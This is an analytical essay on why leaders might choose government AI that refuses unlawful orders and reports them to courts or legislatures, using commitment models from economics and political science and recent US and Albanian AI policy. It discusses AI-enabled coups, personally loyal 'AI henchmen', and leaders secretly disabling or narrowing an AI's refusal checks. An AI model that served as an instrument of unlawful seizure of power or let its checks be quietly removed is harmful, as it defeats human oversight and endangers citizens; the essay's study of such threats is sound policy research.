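# Why leaders in office might bind themselves with AI that answers to institutions

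## Self-binding, and what it would mean for government AI

Self-binding is an officeholder's choice to accept a limit that they will later find difficult or impossible to remove. Economists, lawyers and political scientists know it from central banks, fixed currencies and independent prosecutors. The choice now also arises when governments buy artificial intelligence (AI), because the leader who commissions a system may also decide whose orders it will follow.

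Suppose a president wants AI to take over much of the executive branch's work, such as drafting rules, choosing which tax returns to audit, and planning military operations. One design would carry out whatever the president asks. Another would carry out nearly all of it, but would refuse illegal orders and send a record of them to a court or a legislative committee. The two would behave the same way on most days, but not if the president told the tax office to go after opponents or ordered soldiers to the doors of the legislature.

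*Personally loyal AI* is built to carry out one officeholder's orders whether or not they are lawful. *Institution-deferring AI* is built to act within the law and to answer to courts, legislatures or other authorized bodies, even against an officeholder's order. A planning system that declined to draw up a list of legislators for arrest, and notified a judge, would be an example. The nearest term in legal scholarship is law-following AI, which Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* defines as agents that refuse to follow illegal orders or use illegal means. That definition does not include reporting illegal orders.

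### The people who could refuse

Every ruler depends on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, stall or leak. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organization that studies advanced AI, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar base their argument about "singular loyalty" on this dependence. They observe that even dictators rely on others to stay in power, and that this reliance spreads power through society. A leader has to earn and keep the loyalty of human staff, but developers could make an AI workforce loyal to one person in advance. Once such systems do the work of soldiers and officials, the leader no longer needs the consent of the people they replaced, and those people can no longer stop an unlawful order by refusing to carry it out.

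Such refusals happened in South Korea in 2024, when several commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. According to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, this probably prevented a greater catastrophe. American law also relies on such refusals. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) discuss Justice Sonia Sotomayor's hypothetical of a president who orders Seal Team Six, a Navy commando unit, to assassinate a political rival. Even if the president had immunity, the unit's members would have a legal duty to refuse, backed by the threat of criminal punishment. An AI agent can't be imprisoned, so it has no such threat to deter it. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan use the term "AI henchmen" for AI agents that are loyal without any built-in legal limit. They worry about less visible uses as well as assassinations. For example,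 an AI tax inspector could single out political opponents and leave no record of a decision for a court to examine.

Many soldiers and officials have carried out unlawful orders, but anyone planning something unlawful has to reckon with the chance that they will refuse. A leader who replaces them with machines removes that chance. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar don't think leaders will get slavishly loyal systems by default. They expect pressure for systems that follow the law, especially in government and the military, but worry about how that pressure might fail. A popular president could demand systems that put presidential directives first, with minimal legal checks, and persist despite media outcry and resignations. Or officials could rush out robot soldiers during a standoff with a rival power, having trained them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which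 comes first when the two conflict.

Their argument, published in April 2025, concerns AI much more capable than any that existed then. These systems would surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning. But a plotter would not need a fully automated army. They point out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

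Armed forces are already reorganizing around autonomous machines. On September 30, 2026, US defense secretary Pete Hegseth unveiled an Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone operations (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). By early December, an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for firming up the command (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A drone command still has officers who can refuse orders, but it is unclear how many it will need in ten years.

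### The puzzle

Obedient AI is therefore most attractive to the person with the most say over what the government buys. Even a leader with ordinary goals would find it convenient, because it does not leak, stall or resign in protest. AI that defers to institutions will sometimes obstruct a leader who stays within the law, since statutes are vague and the system may refuse an order that a court would have upheld. Why would such a leader give up obedient AI?

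One possible reason is that people give less power to a leader they distrust. In *The Credible Executive*, Posner and Vermeule (2007) consider a president who means well but cannot prove it. Voters and legislators cannot tell this president from an ill-meaning one who makes the same speeches, so they withhold powers they would gladly have given to the well-meaning one. A well-meaning president can win their trust by accepting a limit that would hurt an ill-meaning president more. Franklin Roosevelt, who had to win support for a war strategy that the public could not fully judge, made the Republicans Henry Stimson and Frank Knox his secretaries of War and the Navy, where they would have inside information and could blow the whistle. The main drawback of such arrangements, in Posner and Vermeule's account, is that the president loses some control over policy.

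By the same logic, a president with no unlawful orders in mind would lose little by choosing AI that refuses them, and might get more authority to use AI in return. This assumes that people who distrust the president can withhold something the president wants, which is not true for some leaders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest another motive in passing, that leaders behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing who would end up with the power, would want protection against coups.

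### What it takes to bind someone

The puzzle is about the *incumbent*, someone who currently holds executive office, such as a president, prime minister, minister or autocrat. Roosevelt was an incumbent from 1933 until his death in 1945. A candidate who promises restraint is not yet an incumbent.

Incumbents find promises easier to make than to keep because of *time inconsistency*, the problem that a policy best to announce today is no longer best to carry out once others have relied on it. In England, for example, promising to repay a loan within a year cost the king nothing at first, but keeping the promise meant giving up the money when the year ended. The Crown took £111,891 in the forced loan of 1604/5, nominally for one year, and by the figures in the Niskanen Center's *The Paradox of Power*, it still owed £20,363 of that, nearly a fifth, in December 1609.

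A *credible commitment* is a promise others believe because breaking it would be impossible or would leave the promiser worse off than keeping it. A king could make a credible commitment to repay his lenders by letting them collect the customs duties until they had their money back. An arrangement people make now to stop themselves from acting later on a temptation they foresee is usually called a *Ulysses contract*. A gambler makes one by asking a casino to turn him away next month.

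The name comes from Homer. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song drew sailors onto the rocks. He plugged his crew's ears with wax, had them tie him to the mast, and told them to tie him tighter if he begged for release. When he heard the song he begged, but the ship sailed on. In *Ulysses goes to Washington*, Reeves says elected politicians do the same when they hand monetary policy to an independent central bank. *Central bank independence* is a central bank's legal and practical freedom to set monetary policy without orders from the government. A *binding device* is the concrete thing that holds someone to a promise, such as Ulysses' rope or the statute that grants a central bank its independence. A treaty, a currency rule or a technical restriction on a computer system can also serve.

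The rope would have done little to restrain Ulysses if his crew had obeyed his orders to untie him once the Sirens began to sing. Any such restraint needs someone else to enforce it and to disregard the bound person's later orders. AI changes this old problem because the enforcer may now be an AI system. An AI personally loyal to a leader could not fill that role, since it would lift the restraint whenever the leader asked.

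Reeves also warns of over-commitment, in which politicians tie policy so tightly to one goal or approach that they lose flexibility and accountability. Ulysses needed to be bound only until he had passed the Sirens, but a president who puts AI into government has no such clear point at which the constraints can be lifted.

It matters whom any such arrangement limits, who enforces the limit, and who can undo it. These may be different people. Roosevelt's appointments limited Roosevelt himself, and Stimson and Knox could enforce the limit by speaking out. Roosevelt could have undone it by dismissing them, but the dismissals would have raised the alarm, which gave the arrangement what strength it had. Other limits look firm on paper but bind only a leader's subordinates, or last only until the leader signs an order revoking them.

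### What governments have required so far

No mandate for AI that can refuse its own leader's orders has turned up among American federal and state measures, or in Albania, which in 2025 named what its prime minister presented as the world's first AI minister. Governments elsewhere may have gone further. The American and Albanian measures are still useful to study because several come close to such a mandate.

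President Donald Trump set current US policy on AI in national security on June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Agencies must ensure that their AI is "steerable, and controllable" and operates in accordance with applicable law. Commanders and agency heads are responsible for ensuring that it is lawful, but they answer to the president. The memorandum does not require a system to refuse any order or to report one to a court or to Congress, and it creates no right that anyone could enforce by suing. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, complained in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights.

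The memorandum's rules for suppliers are much stricter. After a quarrel earlier in the year between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over limits on military use, Trump ordered agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable a system on which US forces depend. The next president can undo all this. Trump's memorandum itself rescinded and replaced one from the Biden years, a change that Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes as a shift from putting caution first to putting speed first.

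A statute is harder to remove than a directive, and some senators have tried to write one. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force by autonomous weapons, but the June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it. Within days, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly that would put the directive into law (Small Wars Journal, 2026). *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the committee's text would also require means for humans to intervene and records of how a system selected its targets, and would bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The House version left more to the Pentagon, and final passage was uncertain that summer.

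Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) comes closest to requiring a machine that refuses unlawful orders. Under the bill, designers would have to build weapon systems that require a designated commander's review before taking any action that contravenes the law. But the designated commander is the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the system, and that officer takes orders from the president, so the review would be a poor check on an unlawful order from the president.

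These proposals are all concerned with people checking machines. ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) quoted Vice President J.D. Vance to the armed services committees as saying that humans and not machines must make decisions over life and death. AI that defers to institutions would have machines check a person, and the two aims can conflict. If a person issues an unlawful order, a rule that always gives a human the last word would give it to that person.

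Laws already in force require less. Under the defense act for fiscal year 2026, intelligence agencies must track the "lawfulness" of their AI along with its safety and efficacy, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*. The act also provides for an AI steering committee, but LawAI points out that Congress gave it no dedicated staff or budget. Many state laws on government AI call for reports, pilot projects or task forces, according to WashU Law's *Government Use of AI*, though New York forbids automated decisions on public benefits without human oversight. California has instead used its purchasing power. An executive order there sets standards for companies that sell AI to the state, but not for the governor. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* calls this approach harder to unwind than policy. The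 companies may have to attest to their safeguards for civil liberties, according to Baker Botts' *California Publishes Executive Order on AI*.

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, promoted Diella, a digital assistant on the government's web portal, to minister and promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible". Handing contracts to a system beyond his control would have been a serious form of self-binding. But the decree made Rama responsible for the virtual minister's establishment and functioning, and a month later DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) found no evidence that Diella had any true decision-making role. Rama was in charge of enforcing the limit that was supposed to bind him, and he was also the person best placed to undo it.

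### Evidence from older limits

There is no working example to study, so the evidence has to come from related cases. Formal models can show exactly when a ruler would gain by accepting a limit, given their assumptions, but not whether actual rulers reason that way. Experiments can isolate a single motive for handing over a decision, such as the wish to avoid blame, though the participants usually have far less at stake than a president. Statistics on central banks cover many countries, but it is hard to separate the effect of a law from the character of the countries that pass it. Histories of currency boards, special prosecutors, inspectors general and emergency powers show how leaders kept or escaped their limits, a few cases at a time. Contracts and military policies show who controls state AI today, but not how a leader would treat a system that refused an order. The enforcers in the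 older cases were also people with careers and reputations to protect, so applying any lesson from those cases to software requires further argument.

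## Models in which a ruler gains by accepting limits

A government that promises low inflation has a reason to break the promise as soon as people believe it. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) made this problem, known as time inconsistency, central to economics. The article examined governments that choose tax rates or monetary policy anew each period. According to the background paper for the Nobel Prize that Kydland and Prescott shared in 2004, the article's key insight was that many policy decisions suffer from time inconsistency.

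### The inflation model

Suppose unions and employers agree on wages each January, based on the inflation they expect that year. If prices then rise faster than they expected, labor becomes cheap relative to what firms sell, firms hire more people, and the government enjoys a boom. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, studied a policymaker with this temptation. In a version with simple numbers, the ruler's loss is

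loss = ½π² − 4(π − πᵉ)

where π is inflation in percent and πᵉ is the inflation people expected. The first term is the harm from inflation, which grows faster as inflation rises. The second is the benefit of surprising people, worth 4 for each point by which inflation exceeds expectations. The ruler wants the loss to be as low as possible, and a negative loss is a gain.

If the ruler promises zero inflation, people believe it, and the ruler keeps the promise, the loss is 0. But once wages reflect the promise, the ruler can do better by breaking it. Each extra point of inflation adds 4 to the benefit and less than 4 to the harm until inflation reaches 4 percent. At 4 percent the harm is 8 and the benefit is 16, so the loss is −8.

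The public can make the same calculation, so people expect 4 percent inflation and set wages to match. The inflation then surprises no one but still does harm, and the ruler's loss is 8. If the ruler instead delivered zero inflation, the loss would rise to 16, because wages set for 4 percent inflation would make labor too expensive and firms would lay people off.

| | Ruler delivers 0% | Ruler delivers 4% |
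|---|---|---|
| People expect 0% | 0 | −8 |
| People expect 4% | 16 | 8 |

Whatever people expect, the ruler's loss is 8 lower with 4 percent inflation than with zero. People know this, so they never expect zero inflation from a ruler who is free to choose, and that ruler ends up with a loss of 8. A ruler who could not inflate would have a loss of 0. The ruler therefore gains 8 by losing the choice, but would want it back every year once wages were set.

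The problem arises in this model even though the ruler is neither greedy nor foolish. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that it arises even in a society of identical households, where nobody's interests conflict. Electoral temptations, such as creating a boom before an election, add to the problem.

A ruler who faces the same public year after year may not need a law, because a good reputation is worth protecting. Suppose that after surprise inflation, people expect 4 percent for one year and then trust the ruler again. A ruler who breaks a promise of zero inflation gains 8 now and loses 8 next year. Since next year counts for less, people won't believe that promise, but they may believe a slightly higher figure, because breaking it gains the ruler less. The lowest believable promise is about 0.2 percent if the ruler gives next year nine-tenths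 the weight of this year, and about 1.3 percent if the ruler gives it half. Barro and Gordon found the same pattern. Inflation lies between its levels under the ideal rule and under complete freedom, and is closer to the latter when the policymaker discounts the future heavily. Reputation therefore does least for leaders who expect to lose office soon, and they have the most to gain from a formal limit.

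A president's promises about AI could have the same problem. Suppose people give the tax office detailed records because the president has promised that the office's AI will never use them against political opponents. Once the office has the records, the president can gain by breaking the promise. If people foresee this, they hide what they can, and even a president who would have kept the promise collects less tax.

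### Lenders and Parliament

Kings had this difficulty with their lenders. If lenders think there is a one-in-five chance that the king will never repay, they must charge 25 percent interest to break even. If the chance is one in fifty, about 2 percent is enough. A king who can credibly promise to repay therefore pays less interest than one who is free to default.

Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that England's Crown gained in this way after the revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary and took firmer control of taxation. In the Niskanen Center's account of their argument, the government could borrow far more at a much lower cost, and the Crown became far more capable of pursuing its own goals, such as winning wars against France. The promise to repay was part of a wider commitment to protect property, which also helped the economy grow and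 so gave the government more to spend.

The political scientist David Stasavage objected that a parliament protects lenders only if people who share the lenders' interests have power in it. Landowners who pay the taxes that service a debt may want the government to default as much as a king does. Stasavage stressed the role of England's Whigs, the party closer to the government's creditors. On this view, the number of bodies that can block a ruler matters less than what their members want.

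The objection applies to legislatures that might oversee AI. Posner and Vermeule observe that Congress is most likely to grant broad powers to a president of its own party, whom it rarely monitors closely. An AI system that reported unlawful orders to a committee of the president's allies would limit the president very little.

Similarly, Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions constrain an autocrat only when they give other members of the elite access to the state, which strengthens potential challengers and leaves the leader less discretion over power and resources. By this argument, a ruling party or council of ministers whose members control nothing would not constrain the leader.

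### An autocrat's captains

Rulers also make promises to the people who fight for them. Myerson's *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008) models the ruler of an island who collects a steady revenue and must occasionally defeat a challenger. Captains bring troops to these battles in return for an income afterward. Because captains are only an expense between battles, a ruler who has won is tempted to stop paying them, and captains who foresee this don't come to fight.

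What a ruler can credibly promise depends on what happens when the ruler cheats a captain. Myerson calls a ruler absolute if the ruler deals with each captain separately, so only the cheated captain finds out and leaves. If the captains meet at a court, the others find out too. At a weak court, all the captains then refuse to fight the next challenger, but the ruler keeps all the revenue until one appears. At a strong court, the captains lose confidence in the ruler, which immediately brings on a challenge, and the ruler falls.

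With a year as the unit of time, Myerson's example has revenue of 90 a year, a challenger every five years on average, and a cost to each captain of 5 per battle. If the ruler and the challenger have 30 captains each, they are equally likely to win. The ruler must then promise each captain 2.5 a year, or 75 in all, to make fighting worthwhile. That leaves the ruler 15 a year, and being ruler is worth 100 after discounting the future and allowing for the risk of defeat.

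The captains would believe this promise only if the ruler had a strong court. A ruler with a weak court could cheat all of them and keep the full 90 a year until the next challenger arrived, which is worth 360. Since 360 is more than 100, no captain would sign up. With a strong court, cheating is worth nothing because the ruler falls immediately. On the eve of the first battle, a leader with a strong court therefore has prospects worth 50, while one without it has no army and no prospects. In the same example, an absolute leader cannot raise a force once rivals have more than about 12 captains, and a leader with a weak court cannot do so once they have more than about 16. A leader with a strong court can sustain an army against rivals with as many as 38.

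The ambitious leader is therefore better off with a court that could depose them. The freedom to cheat supporters would be valuable later, but a leader who kept it would have no supporters and so would never get to use it.

The court may not protect anyone outside it. If the courtiers regard some group as alien, the ruler can cheat its members without losing the courtiers' trust. Myerson thinks a written constitution can restrain a ruler when supporters would react to a violation as if the ruler had cheated one of them. They are most likely to react this way if the ruler kept proclaiming obedience to the constitution while recruiting them, because breaking it would then be a shocking change in behavior.

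Ivan the Terrible and Stalin are hard for Myerson's model to explain, because both abused their own courtiers and remained in power. Myerson argues that an established tyrant can create enough suspicion among courtiers to stop them from acting together, and that the early supporters of such a regime must have misjudged its leader. That may be true, but the model provides no way to estimate how often supporters make this mistake.

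A leader who could replace the captains with loyal machines, paid for in advance, would gain nothing from a court. Supporters who understood this would demand a say over military AI before the leader had it, while they could still refuse to help.

### Trust and the legislature's grant

Democratic leaders also need something from other people, often new legal powers. The well-meaning president in Posner and Vermeule's account cannot get them by pointing to good results, because the effects of security policy may not be clear for decades. Congress and the courts cannot vouch for the president's motives very well either. When they wrote in 2006, Congress had about 22,000 staff to monitor 2.6 million civilian executive branch employees and the armed forces.

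Suppose a legislature must decide whether to let a president use AI to select tax returns for audit and to plan military operations. The country would gain 10 from these powers under a good president and lose 40 under a bad one. The legislature thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the president is good. The expected value of granting the powers is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5, so the legislature refuses. If the president is good, the country forgoes a gain of 10.

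The president then offers to accept checks, under which the AI will refuse unlawful orders and report them to a court. The AI will sometimes refuse lawful orders as well, so the powers are worth only 8 under a good leader, but a bad leader can now do only 10 of harm. The expected value becomes 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 10 = 2.6, and the legislature agrees. It now needs to be only about 56 percent sure that the president is good, rather than 80 percent.

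The legislature has learned nothing about the president's motives. It still puts the chance of a good leader at 0.7, and agrees only because the checks reduce the damage a bad one could do. The president's offer is evidence of good motives only if the checks would hurt a bad leader more than a good one. If a bad leader could still gain 10 from the restricted powers, both kinds of leader would accept the checks, and the legislature could not tell them apart. But if the court would probably catch a bad leader, for an expected loss of 15, that leader would be 5 worse off and would turn the powers down. If only good leaders accept, the legislature can be sure the president is good and expect the full 8.

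Real checks will seldom separate good leaders from bad ones so completely. If half of the bad leaders accept anyway, a president's acceptance raises the legislature's confidence from 70 to 82 percent, just above the 80 percent at which it would have granted the powers without any checks. A legislature that then dropped the checks would give bad leaders a reason to accept them for a while. Posner and Vermeule note that losing control in the present may not deter such leaders, since "many terrifying dictators have been quite far-sighted".

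Checks are worth much less if a leader can secretly remove them. Suppose a bad leader has some chance of secretly switching off the AI's refusals and reports, and so doing the full 40 of harm. If the legislature thinks that chance is above about 29 percent, the grant's expected value is negative and the legislature refuses again. A bad leader who is confident of succeeding also has little to fear from the court, and will accept the checks as readily as a good leader. The offer is convincing only if the legislature can see whether the checks are still working.

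A check can be useful even if the ruler can remove it. According to Posner and Vermeule, an executive order binds the president until the president repeals it, and the repeal may look like a breach of faith. They suggest that before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, George W. Bush could have appointed a commission to examine the evidence for Iraqi weapons of mass destruction and publicly promised not to invade unless it found substantial evidence. Bush would have kept the legal power to invade, but using it against the commission's findings would have hurt him politically if the public noticed.

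Another of their suggestions comes closer to the legislature's bargain over AI. A president who wanted authority to monitor overseas communications could ask Congress to grant it together with a right to sue. Anyone who showed that the government had examined purely domestic calls could collect damages without proving carelessness. Only a president who meant to keep the monitoring of domestic calls to a minimum would want that law. The president would probably need Congress to create this right, since existing funds for paying damages cover only certain kinds of lawsuit. It is uncertain whether damages paid by the Treasury would change how officials behave.

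A bad president can refuse such checks by calling them too burdensome, and an honest president would say the same if they really were. Posner and Vermeule reply that accepting the checks is still evidence of good motives, even though refusing them proves little. They criticize the legal scholar Neal Katyal more sharply. He proposed stronger checks within the executive branch on the grounds that presidents try to escape every constraint, but a president like that would never adopt them. Similarly, a leader who only wants more power will not choose AI that defers to institutions to protect the public, but might accept it in exchange for something the leader wants more.

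### Who would notice

Politicians usually cannot make their promises enforceable by contract. Almendares (2023), in *Committing to Agency Independence*, remarks that the president and the Speaker of the House could hardly write a contract that a court would enforce. An institution created by law may seem no more binding, since the government that passed the law can often repeal it. This raises the question of why anyone would trust an independent central bank more than a finance minister's word.

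Lohmann (2003) argues in *Why Do Institutions Matter?* that a leader who breaks an institution faces an *audience cost*, which is punishment by the people who were watching. Lohmann compares a man who asks a woman over dinner how she would feel about marrying him with a couple who say yes to a priest in front of their relatives. The two at dinner may later disagree about whether anyone promised anything, but the married couple can't. Similarly, a politician who promises low inflation can later claim that reporters misquoted the promise, but one who dismisses a central banker for refusing an order can't pass it off as a misunderstanding, and the dismissal tends to make front-page news.

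The news lets many people respond at once. Voters may turn against the government, unions may demand higher wages to cover the inflation they now expect, and investors may move their money abroad. Other politicians may stop cooperating on unrelated matters. In terms of the inflation model, the ruler still gains 8 from a surprise, but the audience can make the ruler lose more than that.

A leader who chooses an institution therefore also chooses an audience. Voters can remove a government, but they cannot follow complicated excuses. If a country has fixed its currency to a neighbor's, many voters will notice a devaluation, but few will listen to an argument that it was justified. A target for the growth of the money supply has a much smaller audience of bankers, economists and wage negotiators, who can tell a good excuse from a bad one but are too few to decide an election.

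Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, had both kinds of audience. It announced a monetary target every year from 1973 and regularly missed it, but explained the misses to experts, and its reputation did not suffer. Voters paid no attention to those details, though they would have punished a government that let inflation run out of control. The regional governments cared little about inflation, but they appointed most of the bank's council and guarded that power jealously. They also controlled the second house of parliament, whose consent the central government needed to change the bank's legal status. Lohmann credits this messy arrangement with making the bank hard to attack while leaving it room to adapt. (An earlier Lohmann model, from 1992, deals with how far a central banker should give way before the government overrides the bank.)

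A country that copied the Bundesbank's rules would not also gain the Bundesbank's audiences, and adopting rules for AI would not create audiences for them either. If a president fired a judge who received reports from a military planning system, it would probably make the news, but if the president instead had technicians shorten the list of orders the system refuses, very few people would know and even fewer would understand the change. A limit like this list would need expert inspectors who could detect changes to it, and someone prominent enough to make voters care about their findings.

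### Reasons a leader may still refuse

A leader may lack any good way to make such a commitment. Sánchez-Cuenca (1997) points out in *Institutional commitments and democracy* that whatever makes a commitment hard to undo also makes it hard to adopt. A constitutional amendment that needs two-thirds of the legislature and a referendum would bind a president well, but a president who lacks the public's trust may be unable to get it passed. An ordinary law is easier to pass but also easier to weaken. The US Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985 was supposed to balance the budget by 1991 through automatic spending cuts, but it exempted some crucial programs, Congress changed the schedule of cuts in 1987, and the 1991 deficit was $265 billion.

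Giving the enforcer more independence makes the leader's commitment more believable, but it also makes it easier for the enforcer to use that independence against the leader. Even an honest president might balk at an AI whose mistaken refusals nobody in the executive branch could correct.

We can't learn from these models how heavily real leaders weigh such risks. I chose 0.7, 10 and 40 to make the arithmetic clear, but different numbers can change the result. A legislature that started out 85 percent sure of its president would have granted the powers without asking for checks.

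Such a legislature would still have done better with the checks (5.3 rather than 2.5), but the president would have had no need to offer them. Myerson's model also has more than one stable outcome. If captains expect a leader to cheat, nobody fights for that leader, who then has no reason to pay anyone. Local traditions may determine whether captains trust or distrust a leader.

Leaders may also overlook an advantage that the models show, or see it and still prefer control. Posner and Vermeule concede that presidents make mistakes and overlook useful tactics. They also cite the political scientist David Lewis, who found that presidents generally oppose insulating agencies from their control, and that agencies created by executive order are less likely to be insulated than those created by Congress. Whether independent central banks deliver lower inflation is also an empirical question. All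 of these models assume that the leader who accepts a limit is the person it restrains. Jon Elster, who did much to popularize the comparison with Ulysses, came to doubt that assumption.

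## Models in which the limits are meant for successors, subordinates and rivals

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Elster treated constitutions as a way for a society to bind itself, as Ulysses did. He largely withdrew that view in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), where he cited the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who held that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster thought Seip's claim was too strong, but closer to the truth than his own earlier account.

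Some limits look like self-binding but mostly constrain other people. In May 1791 the deputies who were writing France's first constitution voted to bar themselves from the next legislature. Maximilien Robespierre, who had proposed the ban, gave up his seat too, but he kept his following in the Jacobin Club, while many of his rivals lost their main platform.

A president who signs a law requiring government AI to refuse unlawful orders may also want to restrain someone else, perhaps the next president or an ambitious general. The independent counsel law that Jimmy Carter signed in 1978 mostly affected later presidents. The AI law would still bind the president who signed it for the rest of their time in office. But the motive affects which leaders will want such a law and which parts they will try to escape.

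### Successors

A party that may lose the next election has reason to fear what the winner will do with the powers of the state. J. Mark Ramseyer applied this idea to judges in *The Puzzling (In)Dependence of Courts* (1994). He argued that politicians want independent courts if they expect elections to continue and expect to lose them. Otherwise they prefer courts they can manipulate. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party governed continuously from 1955 to 1993, so it had little reason to protect itself from a successor. A ban on door-to-door canvassing had helped the party, and judges who struck it down were more likely to get unattractive postings.

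Ginsburg (2002), in *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, extended the argument to the people who draft constitutions and called it insurance. Drafters do not know whether they will win the election that follows. A constitutional court gives the losers somewhere to challenge the government, and it is cheap because it needs only a few judges. Drafters will therefore choose one if the probability of losing, multiplied by the harm they would suffer from losing, exceeds the trouble they expect from judges who disagree with them.

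France first restricted access to its constitutional court, then widened it. Charles de Gaulle built the 1958 constitution around his own popularity, and he let the new Constitutional Council examine laws only before they took effect and only when certain officeholders asked. In 1974 President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, whose small party led a coalition, gave minority groups in parliament the right to bring cases too, a right his party would still have after it lost power.

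### A model of alternating power

The same reasoning applies to AI. Say that unchecked AI is worth 10 in each period to whoever holds office, because it can audit enemies and watch opponents, and that it costs the side out of office 30. Checks make both figures 0. The incumbent gives each period 0.8 times the weight of the one before, so all later periods together count 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 4 times as much as the present one. If the incumbent's chance of holding power in each later period is *p*, keeping the AI unchecked is worth

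10 + 4 × [10*p* − 30(1 − *p*)] = 160*p* − 110

Accepting checks is worth 0, so the incumbent gains from them only if *p* is below about 0.69.

| Chance of holding power in each later period | Value of unchecked AI to the incumbent | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −30 | Checks |
| 0.6 | −14 | Checks |
| 0.69 | about 0 | Either |
| 0.9 | 34 | No checks |

With even odds of winning each election, the incumbent gives up 10 now to avoid an expected loss of 40 later. Even an incumbent who expects to win, with a 60 percent chance each time, should accept checks as insurance, because a leader loses three times as much when out of office as they gain when in it.

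These figures assume that the AI does not affect who wins. A system that can investigate the opposition's donors and map its networks might have a large effect. If keeping the AI unchecked raises the incumbent's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.9, the value to the incumbent of keeping it unchecked rises from −30 to 34, and the motive for checks disappears. Any chance above 0.69 would be enough to remove that motive. At 0.9, the opposition would expect to lose 134 and would concede a great deal in return for checks, if it still had anything the incumbent wanted.

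Now suppose an incumbent faces an election that either party is equally likely to win and that the AI is not yet ready to influence. Whoever wins will have a 0.9 chance of holding power in each later period. Before the vote, unchecked AI is again worth −30 to the incumbent, because the winner's advantage is as likely to hurt the incumbent as to help. After winning, the incumbent would value it at 34. Both parties should therefore support checks before the election, and the winner should oppose them afterward. Checks are most likely while the next election is uncertain and the AI cannot yet determine its outcome.

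The checks are also worth adopting only if they can outlast the leader who adopts them. If the next government could remove them freely, the incumbent would give up 10 without gaining anything in return. Suppose the checks will either last permanently or vanish after the first period. At even odds, the incumbent should accept them only if the chance that they last is above one in four.

The legal scholars William Landes and Richard Posner had earlier proposed that legislators create independent courts to protect their own laws. Ginsburg objects that a court cannot stop a later legislature from repealing a law. Constitutions are harder to change, so they offer better insurance.

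### Truces, and parties that protect themselves alone

Opponents may also restrain each other without any formal limit. De Figueiredo (2001), in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, models two groups that compete for office. The winner puts its own program in place and decides whether to scrap the other side's. A program is worth 1 to its owner if it stands alone and less if both programs stand. A group that scraps its opponent's program can expect the opponent to do the same from then on.

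With a discount factor of 0.8 and even odds of winning each election, both sides will keep this truce if each gets at least 0.6 from having both programs in place. If one side wins nine times in ten, it will insist on at least 0.92 because it has little to fear from retaliation, so a truce is easiest when the sides are equally likely to win. The political scientist Terry Moe had argued that uncertainty about future elections makes officeholders wreck each other's agencies and protect their own with red tape, but in de Figueiredo's game it makes them more willing to cooperate.

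In a second game, each group can protect its program permanently, for example with detailed statutes and elaborate procedural rules, but protection makes the program work less well. Suppose that having both programs in place is worth 0.5 to each group, which is too little for a truce, and that the opponent leaves its own program unprotected. A group that wins one election in ten will then protect its program even if doing so destroys more than half of the program's value. A group that wins half the time will accept a loss of up to a quarter, and one that wins nine times in ten will accept a loss of only about 4 percent.

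The weakest groups are therefore the most eager to bind their successors, and they will accept the clumsiest limits. De Figueiredo cites the example of American environmentalists, who were long shut out of power, and the Environmental Protection Agency. Only the weak group gives up effectiveness to protect its programs, so they work worse than its opponent's, and this may make the group's weakness seem justified. A party that expects a long time out of office might pass a law giving AI systems so many grounds for refusal that agencies could barely use them. Its successors would then have a respectable reason to repeal the law.

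Statutes protect best where they are hard to repeal, as in the United States, where several bodies can block a new law. In a parliamentary system, the next majority can usually repeal what the last one passed, so the truce matters more.

Stephenson (2003), in *When the Devil Turns …*, models independent courts as a way for rival parties to enforce mutual restraint. In the model, the parties support such courts only if politics is competitive enough, the judges' doctrine is moderate enough, and the parties dislike risk and care about the future. The condition about doctrine would be awkward for AI, because if a system seemed to refuse mainly one party's orders, that party would have no reason to keep it, however close the elections were.

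### Evidence for and against insurance

Insurance theory and theories of trust differ on where the strongest constitutional courts should appear. In Posner and Vermeule's account, leaders accept limits to reassure people who fear them, and smaller parties have more to fear when one party is dominant. Ginsburg argues that the strongest courts should therefore appear where one party dominates if courts exist to provide such reassurance, but where no party dominates if they are insurance.

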